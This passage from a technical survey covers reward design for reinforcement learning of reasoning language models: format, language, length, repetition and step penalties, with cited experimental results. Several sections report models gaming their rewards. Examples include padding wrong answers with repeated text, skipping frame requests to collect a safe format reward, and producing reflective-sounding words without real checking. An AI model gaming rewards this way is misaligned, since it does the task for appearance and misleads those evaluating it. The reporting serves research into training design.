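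Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also makes the size of the penalty matter again and restores the threshold of 0.15 in the example. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, 0% of its test responses were in the required format, compared with 76% with ordinary GRPO and 81% with separate normalisation. The division exaggerates a small penalty, but it may also be what gets a model to learn a rule at all.

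Liu and colleagues also found that reducing the weight of a rule can have little effect. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens and cut the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of AIME responses over the limit barely changed under either method of normalisation, and rose clearly only at 0.25. Their explanation is that a model can shorten its responses much more easily than it can solve harder problems. Giving the bonus only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more responses ran over the limit (12.3% instead of 0.2%).

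### Where the differences within a group come from

The spread of the rewards within a group shows which part of the reward is doing the teaching. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the total reward as O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is any additional score and β is its weight. The variance within a group is then

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

For a penalty, Φ is −1 when the response breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and β is λ.

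If all the responses in a group fail, or all succeed, O is the same for every response. Its variance and the covariance are then zero, which leaves only β²Var(Φ), so everything the model learns from the group comes from the penalty. The update favors responses that follow the rule, even when all the answers are wrong. A penalty therefore has the most influence on the questions that are hardest and easiest for the model, and its influence on the easy ones grows as training succeeds.

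Li and Shi tested the all-fail case by training a model with 8 billion parameters to repair real software bugs that were far too hard for it. With only a final-answer reward, the model averaged about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With added penalties for bad habits, such as repeating a failed command, and credits for good ones, such as running tests, the average rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of this increase was inevitable because the credits directly reward some of these actions. The model still fixed essentially no bugs. A penalty on its own can also teach an agent to stop acting.

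The additional score helps only if it varies between attempts. On a different set of software repairs, Li and Shi considered rewarding the fraction of hidden tests passed, but none of a larger model's 156 attempts passed any, so this reward would have added nothing. They argue that penalties are more dependable because a weak model will usually break a rule in some attempts and not in others.

The covariance term matters when the responses that break a rule are also the ones that succeed. Suppose two responses in a group of four are correct but break the rule, and the other two are wrong but follow it. With a penalty of 0.9, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as with no penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, the correct responses get −0.1 and all four advantages change sign. When the penalty nearly cancels the reward, small differences between responses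 decide the update. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as one reason to normalise each reward separately, because a negative covariance shrinks the shared standard deviation and turns noise into large advantages.

### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A designer can give a model intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best, but only if those rewards take a particular form. The need for such rewards predates language models. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, earning the reward again on every lap.

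Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that rules this out. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. (Φ is the usual letter; here it belongs to a point within a response and not to the response as a whole.) For a language model, a state is the question together with the text written so far. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the additional reward

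F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential might be an estimate of how close the state is to a solution. Moving closer earns a reward and moving away costs one, so a cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing overall.

The additional reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, because it changes the total reward of every response to a question by the same amount. In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, with γ set to 1, the question might have a potential of 0.3. The potential might then rise to 0.6 after a good list of primes and 0.9 after a correct addition, before ending at 0. The three steps earn 0.3, 0.3 and −0.9, a total of −0.3. A response that starts with a bad list might go from 0.3 to 0.1, stay there, and end at 0. Its steps earn −0.2, 0 and −0.1, which is also −0.3. The totals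 match because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. With a smaller γ, the discounted sum cancels in the same way. The ranking of all possible policies is therefore the same with and without the additional reward.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the final potential must be zero in any task that ends after a limited number of steps. If responses could finish with different potentials, their total rewards would change by different amounts, and the best behaviour might change.

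Because of this cancellation, potential-based shaping can have no effect in GRPO. If the trainer adds up the shaping rewards and gives each response a single total, every response to the same question gets the same extra amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping helps only when the trainer credits separate steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using it this way, to spread information about the final result over the response.

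Most hand-written penalties are not potential-based. A response that switches language loses 0.2 and never gets it back. To make the penalty potential-based, the designer would have to let the potential fall by 0.2 at the switch and then return to its usual final value of zero, which would restore the 0.2 before the end. The total would then be the same with or without the switch, so the penalty would no longer discourage switching. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of additional reward can guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which course of action earns the most reward, and that a bonus given at every step can favour long attempts.

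Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) argues that a final-answer reward doesn't account for the drawbacks of long reasoning, so preserving its optimum is undesirable. Its method starts from a potential and discounts longer segments more heavily, which penalizes length. Designers who care about the length or language of the reasoning for its own sake have the same reason to use a penalty. A penalty is dangerous when the designer intends it only to guide the model towards correct answers, because it can also change the optimum.

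Even a truly potential-based reward preserves only the ranking of the finished policies. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, adding such a reward is equivalent to starting with different estimates. The better the potential, the closer learning starts to the solution. In Chen and colleagues' slow regime, a poor start can keep the best pattern rare for the whole run, so two runs with the same optimum may produce models that reason differently.

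## Rules about format and language

DeepSeek-AI gave R1-Zero a rule about format and later gave R1 a rule about language, and many projects have since adopted one or both. Several groups have trained the same model with and without such a rule. Some saw no difference, some saw an improvement, and in a few runs training collapsed. Much of this variation is due to differences in how often successful responses break the rule.

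### What the rules are for

A format rule helps the checker find the answer, and it can also help people. DeepSeek-AI wanted R1-Zero to put its reasoning between tags so that people could interpret and analyse it more easily.

Language rules are meant to keep a model's reasoning readable to the user. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and a model can also reason entirely in a language other than the user's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, competition problems in Spanish, French and Arabic. The model solved more than 90% of them at least once in 16 attempts, but it reasoned in the requested language in at most 0.1% of its responses. Someone who reads only Arabic could use the answer but not follow or check the solution.

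### A penalty for the missing box

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO with eight responses per question and about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems for each model. All ten improved. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3% to 55.2%.

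They also trained these two models with a stricter reward, which gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box. Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues say the penalty does harm because many base models cannot follow the format at first, so it penalizes many correct responses. For example, if the only correct response in a group of four has no box and the only boxed response is wrong, the penalty applies to the correct response but not to the boxed one.

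| Response | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Reward with the −1 rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 1 | 1.73 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |

The rule makes the model less likely to repeat its one correct solution and more likely to repeat a boxed mistake. Open-Reasoner-Zero's milder reward would give all four responses 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

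The prompt may have contributed to Llama's collapse. In the main runs, Zeng and colleagues gave Llama a simple prompt that did not mention a box, because more complex prompts made weak models produce a lot of nonsense early in training. The stricter run therefore either penalised Llama for breaking a rule that was not in its prompt, or used a kind of prompt already known to destabilise such models.

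Qwen's decline is harder to explain because the model rarely broke the format before. The rule may have discouraged long reasoning. A response that hits the limit of 8,192 tokens usually ends before giving a boxed answer, so it receives −1, while a short response with a wrong boxed answer receives 0. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Llama's responses grew longer under the same rule.

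### Models that already follow the format

Other groups added a format reward and saw no harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Adding a format reward made no significant difference to performance. They explain that their models had already learned to format their output from worked examples. *STVG-R1* (2026), on locating objects in videos, reports nearly identical training curves with and without the format reward, again because the starting model already used the tags.

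Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to alternate between thinking and giving partial answers. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen models, which could produce the alternating format from the prompt alone. The format reward levelled off early, while the accuracy reward kept rising. Both methods they compared included the format reward, so the curves show how fast these models learn a format, but not whether the format reward helped or hurt.

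As with R1-Zero's tags, a format reward has an effect only while some responses break the format. Its effect then depends on whether the model also produces correct responses in the right format, which training can reinforce. Llama probably produced too few of these early in training.

Learning the format can also look like learning to reason. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for format scored as well as one rewarded for correctness for the first 15 steps, but then barely improved, even after 100 steps. The paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format. A short experiment could therefore make a format rule look much more useful than it is.

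Some models do need a format rule. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned Qwen models one point for a correct answer and another for the right format. Without the format point, the models often skipped the reasoning, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves. These problems were worst in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and in languages such as Thai and Swahili. Under this reward, a correct response in the wrong format never scores higher than a wrong response in the right format, so the scoring is nearly as harsh as the −1 rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The starting model is the most likely reason the result differs from that of *SimpleRL-Zoo*. But the format point also required at least 100 characters of reasoning, so some of the benefit may have come from making the model reason at all.

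A format reward can help base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. *SSRL* (2025) describes training both kinds of model to search their own knowledge in prescribed stages of thinking, searching and gathering information. The format reward raised both kinds' scores on every benchmark, and without it responses became much longer. This format set out a method for working on the question, whereas a requirement to box the final answer does not.

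### When it is easier to follow the rule by doing less

A model can sometimes follow a format rule by skipping useful work. The model in *FrameThinker* (2025) answers questions about long videos and can request particular frames before it answers. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model stopped requesting frames. A request might be malformed and earn nothing, whereas a guess in the right format safely earned the format reward.

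Suppose a guess is always well formatted and is right 25% of the time. An attempt that requests frames is well formatted half the time, and 60% of those well-formatted attempts are right. With a reward for accuracy alone, requesting frames earns 0.30 on average and guessing earns 0.25. With an extra point for format, requesting frames earns 0.80 and guessing earns 1.25. The project dropped the format reward. A malformed request still ended the attempt with no accuracy reward, so the model still had a reason to format its requests properly.

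*MEM1* (2025) reports a similar loss for an agent that answers questions over several turns. If the agent used the wrong tags, the trainer ended the turn and deducted 1. Training converged faster than with a final-answer reward, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference was 0.466, compared with 0.709. The agent also wrote less, with an average peak of 515 tokens instead of 640. *MEM1* hypothesizes that the penalty limited exploration. Ending the turn may also have lowered accuracy, since the agent could not recover from a formatting mistake.

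To stop a model from rambling, *PrAg-PO* (2026) allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, but this rule could make training collapse early and substantially reduce performance. The paper found that simple format bonuses often worked best.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward, which it calculates from the chain of thought as

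number of words in the target language / total number of words.

The trainer adds this language score directly to the rest of the reward. If the question is in English and 100 of the 1,000 words in the chain of thought are Chinese, the response gets 0.9 for language. A correct answer adds 1, for a total of 1.9, while a wrong response written entirely in English gets 1.0. Occasional switching therefore lowers the reward much less than a missing box does in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The difference can still have a large effect when every response in the group is correct, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

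A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasoned at length. The model mixed languages more as training went on without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek-AI accepted this drop because people prefer readable reasoning. Later papers cite the result as a sign that mixing languages helps a model think. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model, and the drop was slight and appeared on only one of two benchmarks.

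### Whether mixing languages helps

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and counted switches between Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched on 8.8% of problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with final-answer rewards, switched on 77.4%. QwQ switched on only 0.6% of the English versions, so a rule against switching would rarely affect its work on English questions. DeepSeek's models fit the pattern less well. R1 switched on 27.1% of the Chinese problems despite its language reward, while R1-Zero switched on only 10.9%. This contradicts DeepSeek-AI's account, although the discrepancy may come from how the researchers sampled the responses.

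They then blocked English words, so that QwQ-32B-Preview had to answer Chinese questions entirely in Chinese. This lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a given switch would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points. So some switches help and others hurt, which is consistent with *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026). It found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy, but that models that switched more accurately tended to do better.

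Blocking words in a finished model is harsher than penalising them during training, when the model can still adapt. The training studies mostly concern a different behaviour, in which the model switches from the language of the question to one it reasons in better. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained on school arithmetic in Ukrainian with a correctness reward. Its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell to 0.3%. The model reasoned better in English, so training reinforced the switch. A language-consistency reward kept its responses in Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved less. The difference in accuracy was larger in *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), where a model trained on German questions averaged 61.4% when it could switch languages and 52.0% with a consistency reward.

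*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with nine models and 11 training languages. Models rewarded for reasoning in English outscored those rewarded for using the language of the question by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was much wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Both groups had a language rule, so the gap reflects the effect of reasoning in a weaker language. A model free to mix languages might do better or worse than either group.

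Wu and colleagues found that training a model on responses in varied languages improved its accuracy. For each question, they sampled one response in any language and four in randomly chosen languages. On English questions from four benchmarks, the resulting Qwen model averaged 70.6%, compared with 66.8% for one trained only on English responses. Yet by the third pass through the data, it answered more than 99% of the Thai and Bengali training questions in English when free to choose. The other languages seem to have helped the model find better solutions, and a strict language rule from the start would have kept it from exploring them.

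### Rewarding language only when the answer is correct

Li, Li and colleagues found that a language rule need not reduce accuracy. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 43,000 worked solutions in six languages, then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward for either correctness alone or both correctness and language. They averaged their results over five languages other than English.

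| Stage | Correct answers | Reasoning in the requested language | Responses that never finish properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% |
| Then trained on correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Then trained on correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The correctness reward made the model return to English, but this time the switch brought no gain in accuracy. The large drop in accuracy came earlier, during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English solutions alone caused a similar drop, so the extra languages were probably not the cause. The test used only 70 problems and one run per reward, and the two runs also differed in batch size and length limit. It still shows that a model trained enough in a language can keep to it with little or no further loss of accuracy.

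The language reward worked only after the researchers corrected its formula. The reward was originally 0.7C + 0.3L, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is a score from 0 to 1 for using the requested language. A wrong answer in the right language earned 0.3, and wrong answers came to account for between 44% and 82% of all the reward. The researchers changed the formula to C(0.7 + 0.3L), which gives every wrong answer 0 and still gives a correct answer in the wrong language 0.7.

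Dobler and colleagues also gave their format and language bonuses only for correct answers, after early runs in less common languages had collapsed or focused too heavily on the format. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns neither the mathematics nor the format and language rules. The bonuses also cannot teach a language the model never uses, so they rewarded a language only if it appeared in at least 2.5% of the starting model's responses.

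## Rules about length, repetition and visible reflection

Every training run limits response length, and a response that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no final-answer reward. Long responses also take more computing time. Many designers therefore add rules that encourage or discourage longer reasoning. A model can often satisfy such a rule without reasoning any better, and designers have sometimes had to add a second rule to fix the first.

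### A length reward and its repair

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started with only a final-answer reward and later added two rules. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long worked solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' responses grew until many exceeded the 14,336-token limit. Accuracy declined and at one point dropped almost to zero. Overlong responses earned nothing, but this was too weak a deterrent to prevent the collapse.

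Their first repair was the cosine reward, which depends on both correctness and length:

reward = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the length of the response, T is the limit, r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward as the length approaches the limit. As length increases, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the limit gets −10 whatever it contains.

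| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (limit) | −10 | −10 |

The cosine reward is meant to make a model solve easy problems briefly and keep working on problems it would otherwise get wrong. It kept response length and training accuracy much steadier, and benchmark scores improved.

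It also rewarded padding. Lengthening a response from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens lowers the reward by 0.71 points if the answer is correct but raises it by 7.07 if the answer is wrong. If the extra text never changes the answer, the longer response still gets a higher average reward unless the model is right more than ten times in eleven. The same threshold applies to any two lengths below the limit, because the range of rewards for wrong answers is ten times the range for correct ones.

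With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues saw more of this repetition when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

Their second fix was a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. If a sequence of 40 tokens has already occurred in the response, each token in the later copy gets −0.05. If the model copies a passage of 100 tokens word for word, all 100 tokens in the copy are penalised, for a total of −5, while a correct answer earns at most 2. A repeated phrase of fewer than 40 tokens is not penalised.

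Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, which can give each token its own advantage, and gave the penalty its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a token 100 places before a penalised token receives 37% of that penalty, and a token 1,000 places before it receives almost none. With a factor of 1, every earlier token receives the full penalty, including those in any good reasoning before the repetition began.

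Of the three discount factors tested, 0.999 gave the best scores on three of four benchmarks, including 58.0% on MATH-500, compared with 55.7% with no discount (a factor of 1). The steeper discount of 0.99, which concentrates the penalty more closely around the repetition, also helped on MATH-500 but scored worse than no discount on the other three benchmarks.

In a comparison of two runs with the cosine reward, the run with the repetition penalty scored higher on the benchmarks and produced shorter chains of thought. A correct solution seldom needs to copy 40 tokens exactly, so this penalty is unlikely to give a worse method a higher reward than a better one. The comparison shows that the penalty fixed a problem with the cosine reward, but not that a repetition penalty would improve a final-answer reward that doesn't encourage length.

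When the fine-tuned Qwen model was trained with the final-answer reward alone, training collapsed. Training with both rules raised its average on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. Allowing longer responses might not have been enough by itself. In a separate test with both rules, Llama did better with a combined limit of 8,000 tokens for question and response than with 16,000, given the same number of training samples.

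### Paying for length and for reflective words

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested a cruder length reward. A response earned 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, plus its length as a fraction of the limit, so a wrong response could earn at most 0 and a correct one always earned more than 1. But if the responses to a question were all correct or all wrong, the longest earned the most.

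This reward lengthened responses more than any other scheme they tried, and accuracy fell because more responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar result with a variant of the cosine reward that scored longer correct answers higher. Response length rose sharply, and some benchmark scores fell.

Chen and colleagues also encouraged length without rewarding it directly, by training only on questions where correct responses were longer on average than wrong ones. Correct responses are usually shorter. When DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model attempted the 2024 AIME, its correct responses averaged 7,634 tokens and its wrong ones 19,420. This selection, too, made responses longer and hurt accuracy.

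Chen and colleagues also tested a reward for "reasoning actions". A program counted the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" and added 0.05 for each, up to 20 words. The cap was meant to stop the model from learning just to produce these words. Responses again grew longer, but this time accuracy did not fall. The evidence of reward hacking in these experiments therefore concerns length. Chen and colleagues do not show that the extra words improved the model's reasoning. They also do not show that the model exploited the word count, perhaps because the cap limited what it could gain.

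### What a count of "wait" measures

A designer who rewards reflective-sounding words assumes that they are signs of reflection. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, similar words became much more frequent as accuracy rose, but their frequency and accuracy do not always rise together.

When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, its MATH-500 score rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it did not write "wait", "alternatively" or "recheck" more often. In another experiment, they discounted the reward for correctness by a factor of 0.99 per token, so the early steps of a solution got almost no credit for the answer. The model wrote "alternatively" more often, but its MATH-500 score fell to 47.9%, below its 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

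One of its responses, about a quadratic function, shows why. The model suggests an approach, writes "Alternatively", suggests another, then writes that this one looks complicated and that there may be a better way. It does not carry any of these ideas through, but the response would still score high for reflection on a word count.

The words also have other uses. "But" and "however" often just join two statements, and "correct", which was among the words Chen and colleagues counted to track self-correction, also appears in sentences like "the correct answer is 7". A model can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation without using any of the listed words. A prompt can also lead a model to use such words. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt that recommended phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it was about as accurate as one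 trained with a plain prompt.

Rewarding words like "wait" makes counting them an even less reliable measure of reflection, because writing "wait" is much easier than finding a mistake. A more direct measure would be how often a model that reaches a wrong answer corrects it later in the same response.

### Scoring a response by Phi-4-reasoning's rules

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, combined rules about length, format and repetition to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The total reward is

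(8/13) × accuracy score + (1/13) × repetition score.

A correct response has an accuracy score of 1 if it is no longer than 25,600 tokens. Beyond that, the score falls along a cosine curve to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744 tokens. A wrong response scores between −1 and −0.5. Its score rises with length up to 3,702 tokens, then stays at −0.5.

Two format rules override this score. A response that lacks its end marker gets −0.5, and one that misuses the tags around its reasoning gets −1, even if the answer is correct.

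The repetition score penalizes five-word sequences that occur more than five times in a response. It is the negative of the larger of two numbers. The first is the share of all five-word sequences that these repeated ones make up. The second is the count of the most frequent one divided by a fifth of the number of words in the response.

A correct, properly formatted response could be 28,672 tokens long, or about 20,000 words. It could contain "let me check that again" 400 times and no other five-word sequence more than five times.

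- The length is halfway between 25,600 and 31,744, so the accuracy score is 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + cos(π/2)) = 0.75.
- The repeated phrase makes up about 2% of all five-word sequences. Its count divided by a fifth of the words is 400/4,000, or 0.1, which is larger, so the repetition score is −0.1.
- The total is (8/13) × 0.75 − (1/13) × 0.1, or about 0.454.

A correct response of up to 25,600 tokens without repetition would have earned 0.615. Nearly all the difference comes from the length penalty of 0.154, since the 400 repetitions subtracted only 0.008. Like other small penalties under GRPO, even the repetition penalty can have a large effect when the responses in a group otherwise earn the same reward.

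This design gives a model less incentive to pad than the cosine reward did, because lengthening a wrong response beyond 3,702 tokens does not raise its reward. Wrong responses still grew faster than correct ones during training. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the higher reward for longer wrong answers, but that cannot explain any growth past 3,702 tokens. Their version of GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so each token in a long wrong response is discouraged less, which may have contributed to the growth.

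After 90 training steps, accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 63.1% to 78.0%. Scores on a coding benchmark did not improve, and responses across the reasoning benchmarks were about 1.5 times as long as before. Abdin and colleagues do not compare their reward with a plain final-answer reward, so the additional rules may have contributed little to the gain.

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta at the University of Groningen, compared simple and composite rewards by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 school arithmetic questions, with five runs for each reward. With a reward for accuracy and format, the model solved 48.4% of the test questions in GSM8K, a collection of such problems. Two composite rewards added terms for length and repetition, and one of them also had a term for phrases such as "Step 1". With these, the model solved 22.8%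 and 29.9%.

The gap is large, but this is student work on one small model, and even the "minimal" reward contains a format term. The composite rewards also score correct answers higher when they are longer, which is the opposite of Yeo and colleagues' standard cosine reward and resembles the variant that made responses drastically longer. The result may therefore reflect these particular rules more than composite rewards in general.

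### The price of shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often go on checking an answer long after they have found it. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues describe work at Amazon that penalises only the text after the first correct answer. For a correct response, the deduction is

tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens.

If an 8,000-token response first states the right answer at token 5,000, it loses 3,000/8,000, or 0.375. A wrong response loses nothing. A response that starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it loses nothing for the correction, because the count starts only when the right answer appears.

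A penalty on checks that confirm an answer may also discourage checks that would reveal a mistake, because the model, unlike the trainer, doesn't have the right answer and can't predict which result a check will give. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that their trained models less often tried a second method to confirm an answer, and say this may affect performance.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on shorter responses. According to their abstract, the whole procedure shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28% and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 40% and 2.5 points. In their detailed results, the smaller model lost 1.2 points. These are averages over seven benchmarks. The penalty did not cause all of the shortening, since fine-tuning alone shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 10% without any loss of accuracy.

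Two reinforcement learning runs without the fine-tuning show the effect of the length penalty alone. Adding the penalty shortened responses by 17%, from 7,633 to 6,303 tokens, and lowered average accuracy from 69.8% to 68.8%.

### Whether hard problems suffer most

Results differed greatly between the benchmarks in this average. Rakotonirina and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with other length rules, and its scores fell much more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500.

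| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens (seven benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 93.6% | 68.5% | 8,298 |
| No length penalty, limit of 16,384 tokens | 94.0% | 67.0% | 7,633 |
| Fine-tuning, then penalty after the first correct answer | 93.8% | 62.4% | 5,925 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens, later lowered to 4,000 | 93.4% | 55.5% | 5,434 |
| Penalty based on length relative to the rest of the group | 92.2% | 50.2% | 4,583 |

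With the penalty after the first correct answer, MATH-500 responses halved in length with no loss of accuracy, while the AIME score fell by 6.1 points. The drop equals about two problems out of 30, but the scores average 64 attempts per problem, so chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain it. One possible reason is that first answers to hard problems are more often wrong, which makes checking more valuable.

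However, the same training raised the score on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions from 55.5% to 58.5%, and accuracy held up at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500, so difficulty alone does not determine the drop in accuracy.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found a mixed pattern in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which tried to penalise the least useful parts of a response. They split the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens and measured how much each step raised the model's probability of the correct answer. If a correct response was longer than the median correct response to the same question, they divided a length penalty among its steps, giving the largest shares to the steps that helped least. A response of 6,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 would have a total penalty of 0.5.

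Li and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most versions also included step scores that rewarded progress towards the answer.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, penalty on the whole response | 79.5% | 29.8% | 21.9% | 5,146 |
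| Correctness and step scores, no penalty | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.4% | 6,613 |
| The same, with a static penalty per step | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 2,930 |
| The same, with larger penalties on less useful steps | 86.5% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 4,367 |

Compared with the same reward without a penalty, the static penalty per step lowered scores most on hard problems, by 7.3 points on the 2024 AIME but only 2.0 on MATH-500. The penalty on the whole response, however, lowered the released model's MATH-500 score by 3.9 points, while its 2024 AIME score rose by 3.1. Some of that rise may come from training on correctness, since the comparison has no run with correctness alone.

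Larger penalties on less useful steps shortened responses by a third compared with no penalty. Accuracy rose slightly on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME and fell by about a point on the 2025 AIME. When Li and colleagues weighted the step-level part of the reward much more heavily, accuracy fell most on the two AIME sets.

How a rule sets the allowed length probably matters as much as how strongly it penalises long responses. Li and colleagues also tested two versions of an existing method that trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with either version scored about 1 point lower than the original model on MATH-500 but 8 to 9 points lower on the 2024 AIME.

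Their own rule allows more text for questions whose correct solutions are long, and applies no length penalty when every response is wrong. Qwen3-14B trained with this rule used 38% fewer tokens than with ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy was nearly the same (77.6% against 77.4%), and it scored only 0.6 points lower on the 2024 AIME. The step scores may have offset some of the penalty's effect on accuracy, since the GRPO run did not have them.

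## Scoring individual reasoning steps

A final-answer reward does not show where a response went wrong, and a model learns nothing from it when every response fails. Designers use step scores to address both problems. Step scores have improved training slightly in some experiments and ruined it in others. Whether they help a model that never succeeds depends on where the scores come from.

### What a failed response gets right

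Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, measured how much correct work goes unrewarded when only the final answer is scored. They took 3,000 wrong responses that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote during training on mathematics, and used a trained scorer to find the first mistake in each. In 88% of the responses, at least one correct step came before the mistake, and on average 34% of a response's steps came before it.

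The researchers also tested whether these correct openings were useful. The model attempted each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME 32 times. They then cut each wrong response off before its first mistake and had the model continue it 32 times. Eight problems with no correct full attempt had at least one successful continuation, and only one problem showed the reverse pattern. This comparison favours the openings, because a problem with 32 wrong responses could get up to 1,024 continuations, and the model might have solved some of the eight problems with that many fresh attempts.

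### Where the scores come from

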